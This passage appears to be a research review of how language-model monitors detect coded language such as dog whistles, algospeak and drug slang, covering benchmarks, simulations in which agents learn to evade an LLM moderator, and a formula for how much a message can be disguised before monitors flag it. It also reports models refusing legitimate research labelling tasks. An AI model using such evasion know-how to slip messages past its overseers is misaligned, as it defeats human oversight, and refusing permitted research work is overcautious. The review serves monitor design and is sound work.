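According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the Google unit will close Perspective on December 31, 2026, partly because more capable AI has reduced demand for a standalone tool. Newer monitors can reason about what a post means, but they still have to work out which meaning the writer intended.

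### Telling which meaning a sentence uses

Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify the dog whistle in a handful of real messages. It correctly explained "cosmopolitan elite" and "inner city". It also recognised "did you see Kyle?", which sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil", as covertly white supremacist, but it missed the pun and made up another explanation. They had already told GPT-4 in the prompt that the message contained a dog whistle, so the test provides little evidence about whether it would have noticed one by itself.

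Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, ran a larger test with 100 sentences from Reddit and the US Congress. Half of the sentences contained a dog whistle. Another 25 used a word from the glossary innocently, and the last 25 contained no such word. Models had to say whether a sentence contained a dog whistle, point to it and define it. Some prompts gave examples of the task and some didn't. For comparison, 62 crowd workers did the same, choosing the terms and definitions from a list. These are the F1 scores, with the score without examples first and the score with examples second:

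| | Noticing | Locating | Defining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83.1 / 76.0 | 56.3 / 61.4 | 46.7 / 53.0 |
| GPT-4 | 85.7 / 87.4 | 48.0 / 68.2 | 37.1 / 61.9 |
| Mixtral | 61.9 / 80.0 | 45.3 / 62.7 | 43.2 / 59.3 |
| Gemini | 80.0 / 88.3 | 61.5 / 76.0 | 56.0 / 73.5 |
| Crowd workers | 64.8 | 33.6 | 29.7 |

Every model was better at detecting dog whistles than at explaining them. The gap was largest for GPT-4 without examples, which scored 85.7% on detection and 37.1% on explanation. Models sometimes cited other provocative words in the sentence, so a hostile tone may have led them to the right verdict. Relying on tone could work on an angry Reddit comment, but it would fail on a polite speech, where dog whistles are most useful to the speaker.

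The crowd workers did worse than nearly all the models, even though they had a list of answers to choose from. That would be expected if most of the workers belonged to the out-group. The result doesn't show how the models compare with experts, or with people who use the codes themselves.

Kruk and colleagues considered these results too unreliable, so they also tried giving the models more help. They gave each model a dog whistle, its coded meaning and about ten sentences containing the term, and asked which sentences used the coded meaning. To reduce mistakes, they repeated the question up to five times and kept only the answers that stayed the same. GPT-4's precision on coded uses rose as high as 96.2%, but recall fell because discarding inconsistent answers also removed real coded uses.

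Gemini and Mixtral sometimes refused to do this task, often when the sentences contained words such as "terrorists" or "fatherless". Gemini still blocked some answers after the team turned off its adjustable safety filters. In de Kock and colleagues' study, Llama-3.3-70B also occasionally refused to define forum words, mostly when the prompt didn't say the purpose was research. Developers who build a monitor from a general-purpose model need to decide how to handle messages the model refuses to assess. If the monitor treats a refusal as "no problem found", it could let through the most offensive messages.

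Kruk and colleagues then used GPT-4 to build a dataset called Silent Signals. They searched Reddit comments and congressional speeches for glossary terms, found about seven million matches, and had GPT-4 examine just over 100,000 of them three times each. It consistently labelled 16,550, about one in six, as coded. The method misses some coded uses, so the true share could be higher. Even so, a monitor that flagged every match would mostly flag innocent text, which fits Mendelsohn and colleagues' warning that most glossary terms may be used more often in their innocent sense than in their covert one.

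When the team checked 400 Silent Signals examples by hand, 85.3% used the dog whistle with its glossary meaning. This is a better guide to GPT-4's precision than the 96.2% from a test on 124 sentences and 13 terms. The figure rises to 89.4% if it includes examples where the writer seemed to give the term a different coded meaning. For example, the glossary treats "terrorist" as a code aimed at Muslims, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals.

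Most of the remaining errors involved speakers who referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it, which a model can't tell from the coded meaning alone. In 2001 the congresswoman Cynthia McKinney warned that Muslims abroad feared the US campaign against terrorism would become "a war against Islam". GPT-4 labelled her use of "terrorist" as coded because it recognised the association between terrorism and Muslims but missed that she was criticising it.

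Information about who wrote a message ought to help a model recognise dog whistles. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) compares open-weight models on expert-labelled German posts, with and without the author's name and username. The names helped most of the older models, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b improved only from an F1 of 78% to 79%, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b stayed at 68%. A name adds little unless the model already has some information about the author, so the author's earlier posts might be more useful.

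Newer models also make different trade-offs between missed codes and false alarms. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) reports a test on Chinese online reviews, with a prompt that defined coded language and gave examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision. GPT-5-mini led on none of these measures. Neither this test nor the German one isolates dog whistles, so they don't show how much newer models improve on GPT-4's results.

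### Responding to a prompt that contains a dog whistle

In *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked at what chatbots write when a user's request contains a dog whistle. Their benchmark, DogBench, inserts 223 terms from Mendelsohn's glossary into 50 templates to make 11,150 prompts. A template might ask for a speech supporting the term, a joke about it or a short story. For comparison, the team put openly offensive words into the same templates for another 5,900 prompts. Ten models replied, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the replies.

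The judge marked 16.7% of replies to dog-whistle prompts and 3.8% of replies to openly toxic prompts as harmful. All ten models showed the same pattern, with rates on dog-whistle prompts ranging from 11.8% for Phi-4 to 24.6% for Mixtral-8x7B. Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training has taught models to resist openly harmful language but left them vulnerable to coded language. That may be true, but the two rates are less directly comparable than they appear.

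One problem is that Claude scored replies to the two kinds of prompt on different scales. For toxic prompts, the options were refusal, harmless and harmful. For dog-whistle prompts, Claude was also given the term's hidden meaning and had separate options for implicit and explicit harm, both of which counted as failures. Nearly all the dog-whistle failures were implicit. For example, Claude marked 0.33% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to dog-whistle prompts as explicitly harmful, and 5.8% of its replies to toxic prompts as harmful.

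Those two figures aren't strictly comparable either, because a reply to a toxic prompt could count as harmful for justifying a prejudice, even without an insult or threat. But the judge had instructions to look for coded harm in only one of the two conditions. A fairer test would use the same scale for both conditions and include ordinary terms with no coded meaning, to measure how often the judge finds harm where there is none.

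The choice of terms is a bigger problem. DogBench's list includes "property rights", "public school", "cut taxes" and "religious freedom", all of which people use every day without a hidden meaning. One template is a request for an editorial supporting the term. A model that writes a conventional defence of property rights has done what most users would want. Under the judge's rules, though, a reply is implicitly harmful if it defends a policy that would reasonably signal exclusion when read through the hidden meaning. The word "reasonably" gives the judge some discretion, and Claude may have passed many such editorials.

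A harmful score could therefore mean that the model didn't know the code, that it knew the code and went along with it, or that it knew the code but sensibly assumed the user intended the ordinary meaning. Only the first is a failure to decode. An openly offensive word has no innocent reading, so even a model that recognised every dog whistle would probably refuse more of the toxic prompts than of the dog-whistle prompts.

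The type of request made a large difference. On average, the judge marked 21.3% of replies as harmful when the template favoured the term and 13.5% when it opposed it. The rate was also higher for requests for humour (21.5%) than for requests for opinions (11.8%). One template asked the model to explain the term's implicit meaning. The judge marked none of the replies to it as harmful for six of the ten models, and at most 5.6% for any model. DogBench doesn't test whether these explanations were right, so a confident explanation of the wrong meaning would count as harmless.

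The published rates also seem to rest on far fewer than 223 terms. On the template that asked for an explanation, they differ by multiples of 2.78 percentage points, or one in 36. With all 223 terms, the steps would be about 0.45 points. If the team scored only 36 terms, its choice of terms would matter a great deal, because a sample full of everyday phrases would produce different results from one full of obscure internet codes.

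### Model size and the judge's advantage

DogBench includes two pairs of models that differ mainly in size. These are the percentages of their replies that the judge marked as harmful:

| Model | Dog-whistle prompts | Openly toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.0 | 3.7 |

The larger model in each pair did slightly worse on dog-whistle prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may recover the hidden meaning better and then write text that fits it. This is plausible, but DogBench has no questions about what the models understood, so it can't distinguish this from other explanations. The difference between the Qwen models is also tiny, roughly 16 replies if each model answered about 1,800 prompts (36 terms in 50 templates).

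Claude's task as the judge was closer to a monitor's job than the ten chatbots' task was, because Claude scored another model's text. People agreed with its scores on 92.6% of 500 randomly chosen replies, compared with 88.4% for GPT-5 on a sample. Most replies were harmless or refusals, so agreement on the harmful ones could have been considerably lower.

Claude was also given the term and its hidden meaning with every dog-whistle reply, information that a monitor may not have. GPT-4 had the same help when it sorted the examples for Silent Signals. An overseer can supply this information from a glossary, but only for terms that somebody has listed. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) deals with finding unlisted ones. Liu and colleagues report no test of Claude on the same replies without the hidden meanings, so their results do not show how many of the codes it could recognise unaided.

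## Finding new codes as they change

Once outsiders know a code, it no longer hides much, so its users have a reason to replace it. A monitor that relies on a fixed list therefore gets worse over time, and the codes it misses are likely to be the ones people are using now.

### Why codes get replaced

The name "Willie Horton" stopped working as a covert appeal, or dog whistle, once critics exposed it. During George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign, a television advertisement featured Horton, a Black man who had committed rape while on leave from a prison sentence for murder. Mendelsohn and colleagues, who draw on books by Tali Mendelberg and Ian Haney-López, report that the advertisement appealed strongly to white voters. Critics soon called it racist.

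Mendelsohn's team scored phrases in US congressional speeches by the average ideology of the members who used them, based on voting records. In 1988 the members who mentioned Horton were extremely conservative. The average soon moved towards the liberal end, presumably because liberals were citing the advertisement as an example of racism. A monitor that kept flagging the name would have flagged many of the dog whistle's critics.

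Some dog whistles still work after they are exposed. People have many ordinary reasons to say "inner city", so a speaker can still deny the second meaning, whereas few politicians had an innocent reason to mention Horton. Ordinary phrases can also become dog whistles. Conservative members have used "property rights" increasingly often relative to liberals since the 1960s, while "welfare reform" began to shift only in the 1990s. These trends don't prove that anybody meant the phrases covertly, but they suggest that a list can include codes that no longer work and miss phrases that have recently become codes.

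Codes also hide less as they become popular. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, the study of Chinese reviews on Google Maps, is named after a pun in which the Chinese for "not tasty", said quickly, sounds like the Chinese for "newspaper eat". The researchers found 184 different coded expressions, 111 of which appeared only once. The most common appeared 102 times, but it is a playful spelling of an everyday grammatical particle and hides almost nothing. The researchers argue that funny, recognisable codes spread and hide less as they do, while obscure codes hide more but are harder to read. For example, even the annotators struggled with a row of emojis that meant the ginger was like ginseng.

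### Searching for dog whistles that nobody has listed

*Making FETCH! Happen*, presented at a computational linguistics conference in 2025, sets a test called FETCH! for finding unlisted dog whistles. It also describes a system, EarShot, that attempts the test in these steps:

1. The researchers take a large collection of posts and find which terms from Mendelsohn's glossary occur in it. They give the system a fifth of these terms as seeds and hide the rest.
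2. EarShot turns every post into an embedding. For each post that contains a seed, it looks up the most similar other post, on the theory that dog whistles turn up in similar company.
3. A language model reads the similar posts and lists any dog whistles it sees. Its prompt defines the term, so this is cued detection.
4. The researchers compare the list with the hidden terms to work out its recall and precision.

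A cheaper version of EarShot replaces the third step with one that keeps only the posts a classifier or language model flags as suspicious, then extracts keywords from them. The researchers also tried Word2Vec, an older method that finds words used in similar contexts to the seeds. The table gives the best version of each method, judged by a score that favours precision.

| Posts | Word2Vec: precision / recall | EarShot with keywords: precision / recall | EarShot with model's list: precision / recall |
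|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, a dog whistle in every post | 5.5% / 8.4% | 14.9% / 13.5% | 20.3% / 56.3% |
| Gab, a far-right network | 1.6% / 4.1% | 14.8% / 1.7% | 3.0% / 13.6% |
| Twitter, the "realistic" set | 3.0% / 1.5% | 10.0% / 1.5% | 0.9% / 60.3% |

On Twitter, Llama-3.1-8B found 60% of the hidden terms, but it made more than 100 wrong suggestions for every right one. The keyword version made far fewer wrong suggestions but found only about two of the terms. The researchers name "illegal immigrants" and "illegal aliens" as terms it detected, but a human moderator would need little help to find those.

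Even the realistic set is easier than ordinary Twitter, because one tweet in seven contains a glossary term. The researchers built it by combining 6 million tweets that contained no glossary term with 1 million that did.

The precision figures are probably too low, though, because a dog whistle missing from the glossary counts as a mistake, and EarShot is meant to find such terms. When the researchers read its suggestions, they found several plausible new dog whistles. Some Gab users, for instance, used "Wakandans", after the fictional African country in *Black Panther*, as an insult to Black people. But the researchers also counted "oligarchy" and "brainwashing" as new dog whistles. A few hostile posts use these words conspiratorially, as they do many others, and a monitor that added both to its list would flag a lot of ordinary political argument.

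The recall figures may be too generous, because every hidden term came from a published glossary that the models may have seen in training.

None of the systems found emoji dog whistles such as the glass of milk or the "OK" hand sign. They also had trouble with recent terms and missed "jogger", which became a racist code in 2020 after the shooting of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running. They usually found older, better-known terms, though on Reddit they found a few newer ones, such as "genderist". They also missed "Federal Reserve", which people mention for all sorts of reasons, and "Willie Horton".

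These tests used small language models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A current model would probably reject many of the bad suggestions, and it would recognise "jogger" as a code. It would still have to detect codes that appeared after its training.

### Slang that no model could have learned

In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on drug slang with stronger models: GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt gave the models the subject to look for by asking whether each tweet referred to opioid use.

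The researchers began with slang that the models already knew. In a sample of tweets from September 2022, only about 7% of those containing "fenty" were about fentanyl, and most of the others were about a make-up brand. Of the 5,895 tweets containing "smack", 28 (0.5%) were about heroin. GPT-5 found 25 of these and wrongly flagged five other tweets, while Gemini found 27 but wrongly flagged 45.

To imitate new slang, Carpenter's team took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 about other things, each containing one of eight ambiguous words. They replaced those words with Pokémon names. A model could not have already learned that a particular Pokémon meant heroin, so it had to infer this from the rest of the tweet.

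Before the replacement, the models classified at least 90% of the tweets correctly. Afterwards, their average recall was 58.7%, with precision of 98.1%. A word list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration caught 10% of the altered opioid tweets, and only because they contained other words on the list.

The models may have missed 41% of the tweets mainly because the tweets gave too little context. If someone writes only that they miss their blues, replacing "blues" with an unfamiliar name removes the only clue to the subject. Carpenter's team didn't ask people to read the altered tweets, so it isn't clear how many anyone could have recognised. Pokémon names also differ from real slang, which often borrows everyday words. The names could make a tweet look suspicious or seem to be about the game. Precision was high because the models raised very few false alarms on 80 innocent tweets, but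 that sample is too small to predict how many they would raise among millions.

Still, a monitor can expose a new code without catching every post that uses it. If it recognised 59% of those posts, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one of any three about 93% of the time. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a few examples could be enough for a researcher to spot the new word and search for it elsewhere. But a person or another program would have to notice that the flagged posts had a word in common.

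The models sometimes recognized drug references that the human annotator missed. All four labelled a tweet containing "actavis" as opioid-related, but the annotator and all six word lists in that comparison did not. Actavis is a drug company that used to make a codeine cough syrup. The researchers concluded that the models were probably right, though all four answers still count as errors against the answer key.

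### Describing how codes work

A developer can tell a monitor how people tend to make codes instead of listing the codes themselves. Firoozfar and colleagues sorted these methods into 11 classes with 33 subtypes. They drew up categories from earlier research, checked them against real posts and added what was missing. They repeated this until a fresh sample of 300 posts needed no new class.

They then tested whether the descriptions helped GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash find coded language in 2,000 posts, 1,400 from TikTok and 600 from Bluesky. Two annotators had marked the coded posts and phrases before assigning them to classes, so the taxonomy was less likely to affect what they counted as coded. The same models also judged 800 of the Chinese reviews. All prompts, including those without the taxonomy, contained four examples and an instruction to look for coded language.

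| Model and posts | Accuracy without taxonomy | Accuracy with taxonomy | Coded phrases found without | Coded phrases found with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, English | 78.5% | 84.3% | 48.3% | 62.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6, English | 82.2% | 83.2% | 61.8% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, English | 79.8% | 82.8% | 53.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.4, Chinese | 58.3% | 70.0% | 12.1% | 36.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Chinese | 71.9% | 80.7% | 35.7% | 61.6% |
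| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Chinese | 54.9% | 62.9% | 9.1% | 24.1% |

The taxonomy raised accuracy in every row, but the models still missed at least a third of the coded phrases, even though they got credit for phrases that only half matched the annotators'. A monitor that flags posts quite well can still be poor at finding new terms for a glossary.

The taxonomy also led both models to flag more innocent posts, which accuracy alone doesn't show. With it, Sonnet 4.6 found 80% of the coded English posts, up from 72%, but wrongly flagged 14% of the innocent ones, up from 9%. GPT-5.4 found 77%, up from 60%, while its false-positive rate rose from 7% to 10%. Most of GPT-5.4's improvement came from Bluesky, where its accuracy rose by almost 13 points, compared with about 3 on TikTok.

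Two of the four older taxonomies that Firoozfar and colleagues tried made all three models less accurate on the English posts than using no taxonomy. The team thinks this is because those taxonomies cover fewer methods, and a model may treat the list in its prompt as complete. Removing any one of the 11 classes in the team's own taxonomy lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points.

The next table shows how often GPT-5.4 flagged the English posts that contained each kind of code.

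| Kind of code | Posts | Flagged without taxonomy | Flagged with taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered letters or symbols | 151 | 80% | 94% |
| Similar sounds | 331 | 65% | 76% |
| Abbreviations | 240 | 59% | 72% |
| Ciphers and similar rules | 63 | 59% | 95% |
| Existing words or signs with a new agreed meaning | 128 | 56% | 71% |
| New words built from old parts | 56 | 52% | 82% |
| Nicknames for particular people or companies | 29 | 62% | 100% |
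| Euphemism and vagueness | 135 | 65% | 76% |
| Metaphor and association | 45 | 73% | 93% |
| Emoji and other pictures | 72 | 83% | 93% |
| Other languages or scripts | 10 | 40% | 80% |

GPT-5.4 flagged most posts with coded emoji even without the taxonomy, which is encouraging because EarShot found none. But flagging a post is easier than identifying the code in it. With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 flagged 95% of the posts containing ciphers but identified only 45% of the enciphered phrases.

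### What a description of methods can and cannot replace

Descriptions of the methods people use to make codes may stay useful for longer than word lists because people reuse the same methods to make new codes. A model given a description of how people swap letters for symbols can recognise a swap it has never seen. Of the 1,737 coded phrases in the English posts, 257 combined at least two methods. GPT-5.4 found 147 of these with the taxonomy and 101 without it.

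Word-based classifiers lack this kind of general knowledge. Firoozfar's team trained two of them and tested them on posts gathered with different search terms from those used for the training data. Both were right about 68% of the time, while every language model scored at least ten points higher, with or without the taxonomy.

Monitors are weakest at detecting ordinary words that people have agreed to give a new meaning, as when "accountant" can mean a sex worker. Such a word has no odd spelling, pun or symbol to mark it as code, and knowing that such codes exist isn't enough to work out which of thousands of ordinary words to suspect. The monitor has to rely on context, as the models did with the Pokémon names, or on somebody who knows the code. Many dog whistles, including "cosmopolitan" and "inner city", are of this type.

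A taxonomy can also go out of date, though probably more slowly than a list. Firoozfar and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure has no rules for adding new classes once the taxonomy is in use. They also haven't shown that the taxonomy lasts, because they collected all the English posts within about eight months. Testing that would require posts written a year or two after the taxonomy was finished.

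### Coded reviews in Chinese

GPT-5.4 without the taxonomy was right about 58% of the Chinese reviews, when calling every review innocent would have scored 51%. The low scores may partly reflect difficulty with another language, but the instructions probably contributed too. The models were told to count an expression as coded only if its real meaning was "content-sensitive or policy-restricted", or likely to attract moderation. A cute spelling of a grammatical particle meets neither condition, and it is doubtful whether "not tasty" does, so a model that followed the rule carefully would have lost marks.

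The researchers who collected the reviews got results that support this explanation. With a prompt they wrote for this dataset, DeepSeek-V3.2 found 79% of the coded reviews, with 77% precision, and GPT-5-mini found 80%, with 69% precision. With the taxonomy but the wrong rule, DeepSeek V4 Flash found 26% and GPT-5.4 found 42%. The two tests used different models and samples, but newer models are unlikely to have become so much worse at reading Chinese puns. An overseer who wants a monitor to find new codes should be careful about telling it which subjects the codes will concern.

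Coded reviews are very rare in practice. The researchers read all 5,391 Chinese-language reviews in a set of US restaurant reviews and found 19 that used coded language, or 0.35%. Coded reviews make up almost 12% of their finished dataset. If DeepSeek-V3.2 made mistakes at the same rate on ordinary reviews as on that dataset, only about one in twelve of the reviews it flagged would be coded.

To find more examples, the researchers built a dictionary of 100 coded expressions, searched about 118,000 reviews for them and checked the matches by hand. They added any new expressions to the dictionary and searched again until nothing new appeared. They also checked reviews whose English translations contained untranslated Chinese sounds. The method works well for variations on known codes but, as the researchers acknowledge, it could miss codes that appear only in reviews that contain no listed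 expression and translate smoothly. Even the answer key is therefore likely to be missing the most original codes.

They also tested whether decoding helps models interpret reviews, by asking them to guess the star ratings. GPT-5-mini's mean squared error was 0.68 on coded reviews and 0.55 after the researchers replaced the codes with their meanings, close to its 0.52 on reviews without codes. Decoding made no real difference for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.80 before and 0.82 after). That model may already have interpreted the codes correctly, or the coded reviews may have been harder to rate for other reasons.

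### The cost of being obscure

People who use algospeak can't change their wording without limit, because they want a wide audience to understand them. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure how understanding and detection fall as the wording moves further from the original. They describe understanding with an S-shaped curve:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))).

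Here U is the share of readers who recover the meaning, d is the amount of alteration, α is how steeply U falls as d increases, and β is the value of d at which half of the readers still understand. β is higher when readers share more background with the writer. If D(d) is the chance that a monitor flags the message, a writer who wants to be understood without being flagged does best at the value of d where U(d) × (1 − D(d)) is highest.

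The experiment started with 20 false statements about COVID-19. The researchers altered each statement in seven ways, each at five levels, from about 10% to about 50% of the words, which gave 700 messages. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, then judged whether each message contained misinformation and tried to restore the original words.

Detection fell significantly as alteration increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and alteration method, and the ability to restore the original words fell in 33. The method mattered more than the model. When words were respelled, for example, GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the messages at the heaviest level of alteration and could restore most of the words.

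With unfamiliar code words, by contrast, every model could no longer restore most of the words after about one substitution, but missed half of the false statements only after 1.7 to 3.7 substitutions. (The study gives GPT-4o-mini's figure for missed statements as both 2.7 and 3.7.) The models were therefore still flagging messages they could no longer fully decode, presumably because the rest of the sentence revealed the subject. This is good for catching misinformation, but the flag would do little to help a reviewer who wanted to know what the code word meant.

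The study used models as both the audience and the monitor, with no human readers. Its results therefore compare two abilities of the same models and don't measure how many people would understand a message that a monitor missed. People who already share a code word don't have to work out its meaning. For them β is high, and the writer can confuse a monitor with little loss of understanding. The measured trade-off is most relevant to messages for strangers and least relevant to messages within a small group that has its own vocabulary.

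### Simulating the cycle

Some researchers have tried to watch codes develop by having language models act as both speakers and moderators. In *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*, by Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), two agents try to pass each other information on a banned subject while a third model moderates. The moderator ends the conversation when it detects a violation, and the agents revise their approach before the next round. An earlier simulation, *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (2024), has the same two roles.

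Over 50 rounds, the agents generally managed longer conversations before the moderator stopped them, and they passed on more of the information correctly, though some models did worse at the end than in the middle. The agents were much better at conveying the details of an imaginary pet sale than a four-digit number, which gave them less to hint with. GPT-4o's conversations lasted longest.

Forty people then read some of GPT-4o's successful conversations and gave them average scores of at least about 3.4 out of 5 on most measures, including how easily they could grasp the implied message. They knew beforehand that the speakers were under moderation, a strong cue that an ordinary reader, or a monitor without instructions, wouldn't have.

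These agents faced a moderator that was easier to evade than the ones real users face. It was GPT-4o-mini throughout, backed by a keyword filter, and it did not adapt to the conversations it missed. Real moderators learn over time, which is why "Willie Horton" stopped working. A simulation in which the moderator also adapted would better show how long a new code lasts before outsiders recognize it.

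## Whether larger models and more reasoning close the gap

The obvious remedy for a monitor that misses hints is a better model. That model may have more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), newer training data that covers more recent codes, or more instruction tuning (further training on requests paired with good responses). It may also write out more reasoning before it answers. A new release usually changes several of these at once, so it is seldom clear which change raised the score.

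### Size and instruction tuning

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, compared models on 600 short exchanges like Alan and Barb's, in which an indirect reply means yes or no. They wrote out each exchange twice, once ending "which means no" and once ending "which means yes", and gave a model credit if it rated the right version as more probable. ChatGPT and GPT-4 didn't reveal their probabilities, so those two had to write the answer. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%. These are some of the models' scores, in per cent:

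| Model | Training after basic text prediction | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | none | 54.2 | 65.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | none | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| Cohere, 52 billion | none | 58.5 | 65.1 |
| Cohere-command, 52 billion | a new instruction for each example | 60.2 | 75.4 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | one instruction for each dataset | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | conversations | 53.4 | 53.3 |
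| GPT-4, size unknown | a new instruction for each example | 81.8 | 82.0 |

The two Cohere models give the clearest comparison, because one is an instruction-tuned version of the other. With five solved examples in the prompt, the tuned version scored ten points higher, and it also beat untuned models more than three times its size. Varied instructions seem to have mattered, since Flan-T5, which was tuned with only one instruction per dataset, did much worse. But OpenAI and Cohere did not disclose their training details, so Ruis and colleagues couldn't rule out other causes.

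Tuning may have partly taught the models how to answer rather than how to interpret. Giving the tuned Cohere model a single example raised its score from 60.2% to 72.8%. Examples with random labels worked just as well, so the examples probably taught the model the answer format rather than how implicature works.

Size did help models that had this tuning. Four OpenAI models from one series, from smallest to largest, scored 56.5%, 64.5%, 69.0% and 72.3% without examples. GPT-4 did better, but its lead over the tuned Cohere model came mostly from replies that need little context, such as "Some" in answer to "You know all these people?" The two did about equally well on replies that depend on the situation, such as "I've gotta get up early" in answer to an invitation to stay for a drink.

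Among newer models, accuracy on these exchanges doesn't consistently rise with size either. Cao and colleagues tested models on the full set of 718, and Llama-3-8B got 69.5% right while the newer, much larger Llama-3.3-70B got 64.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 85.8%, about the same as people.

In *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, Gole and Miranskyy (2025) tested models from 2020 to 2023 on political comments from SARC, the Reddit dataset. Half of the comments were sarcastic. Among GPT-3 models trained on the dataset, accuracy rose steadily with size, from 73.8% with 0.4 billion parameters to 81.0% with 175 billion. But Llama-2 reached 82.9% with only 7 billion, perhaps because the researchers tried many training settings for Llama-2 and only the defaults for GPT-3. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 83.5%, less than a point higher.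 That matched the average person in Khodak and colleagues' study, though people there had the easier task of choosing between two replies.

Without this training, most of the models did no better than guessing, and some new releases were worse than the ones they replaced. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 59%. The June version scored 50% because it labeled almost every comment sincere, and the November version scored 58%. GPT-4 improved from 60% to 72% over the same period. Anyone who updates a monitor's model should therefore test it on sarcasm again, even if the new model is better at most other things.

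The effect of newer training data is harder to isolate, because none of these comparisons changed the data alone. A model with recent data can still miss recent codes. The models that missed "jogger" in the FETCH! tests came out three or four years after it became a racist code. Larger models also don't always respond better to codes. In DogBench, they wrote slightly more harmful replies to prompts containing dog whistles.

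### More reasoning before the answer

Ruis and colleagues also gave models examples with the reasoning written out, which raised GPT-4's accuracy from 82.0% to 86.5%, level with people. In one exchange that models kept getting wrong, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it." The reply sounds like a no, but it implies that a bus exists. GPT-4 got this wrong with all six wordings of the ordinary prompt, but got it right with five of the six when it reasoned first. The older text-davinci-001 did worse with reasoning, falling from 74.5% to 67.3%.

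Those prompts changed the model's input as well as how much it wrote. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of reasoning by turning it on and off, or varying its amount, in the same models. In Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers and by 10.7 points on figurative language. But with sentences such as "Some boys play", which usually suggests that not all of them do, the model drew that inference about 39% of the time without reasoning and about 11% with it.

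The larger Qwen3-32B shifted even further towards the literal reading. Kou and colleagues found a similar shift in 30 of 40 open models for at least one of the words "some" and "or" (which usually suggests "not both"), and in GPT-5 for both. DeepSeek-V4 shifted in the opposite direction on "some", and the direction of Claude Sonnet 4.6's shift depended on the format of the question.

The team also cut the reasoning short at various points and forced an answer. Compared with no reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 37 points more often after 128 tokens but 22 points less often after 1,024. The reasoning tends to reach this everyday meaning of "some" early and reject it later because "some" is logically compatible with "all". Long reasoning could therefore make a monitor worse at catching certain hints. For example, someone who writes "I did some of the safety checks" is probably admitting to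 skipping others, but a monitor that reads "some" in the strictly logical sense would miss the admission.

### Telling a model what to reason about

The content of the reasoning can matter more than its length. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) put a short account of either Grice's theory or Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory into the prompt and told the model to reason along those lines. Relevance theory holds that listeners look for an interpretation worth the effort of working it out. They tested the model on 520 questions from PragMega.

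GPT-4o scored 84.2% when it answered directly and 87.7% when it reasoned step by step. The Grice prompt raised this to 94.0% and the relevance prompt to 93.5%. Microsoft's phi-4 gained the most, rising from 78.1% to 87.7% with the Grice prompt, while Llama-3.1-8B gained only about three points. Across the models and prompts, longer answers were only slightly more accurate.

The team then checked whether any learned-sounding instruction would work. Telling GPT-4o to think in line with graph theory left its score at 84.0%. A prompt explaining an invented "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory", in which a remark's meaning depends on how far apart the speakers are, produced 86.9%. Giving only the invented theory's name produced 90.0%, about the same as giving only Grice's name (90.2%). The word "pragmatic" may have been enough to suggest that the remarks weren't literal. Explaining Grice's theory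 scored about four points higher than giving only his name, so the content of the theory did help.

Grice's assumption that speakers are cooperating could hurt a model's performance when they are lying. On PragMega's questions about polite deception, GPT-4o scored 97% with or without the Grice prompt, but the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 82% to 72% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 77% to 66%. Sato and colleagues didn't measure how often their prompts made a model find an implication in a plain remark, which an overseer would need to know before using such a prompt on every message.

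The newest models have less to gain from this help. With little or no reasoning and no theory in the prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 97% on the PragMega questions that Cao and colleagues used.

### Training on written-out reasoning

Training can build this kind of reasoning into a model, so the prompt doesn't have to ask for it. In *Understand the Implication* (2025), Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues trained three models of one to two billion parameters on indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. They compared training on the correct labels alone with training on labels plus short explanations written by GPT-4o-mini. Adding the explanations raised F1 by an average of 11.1 points across the three models and two training methods.

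More than half of that gain comes from one of the six comparisons. Training on labels lowered Llama-3.2-1B's score from 56.5% to 44.8%, and training with explanations raised it to 82.3%. The average gain in the other five comparisons is just under six points, and in one of them the explanations made the result worse.

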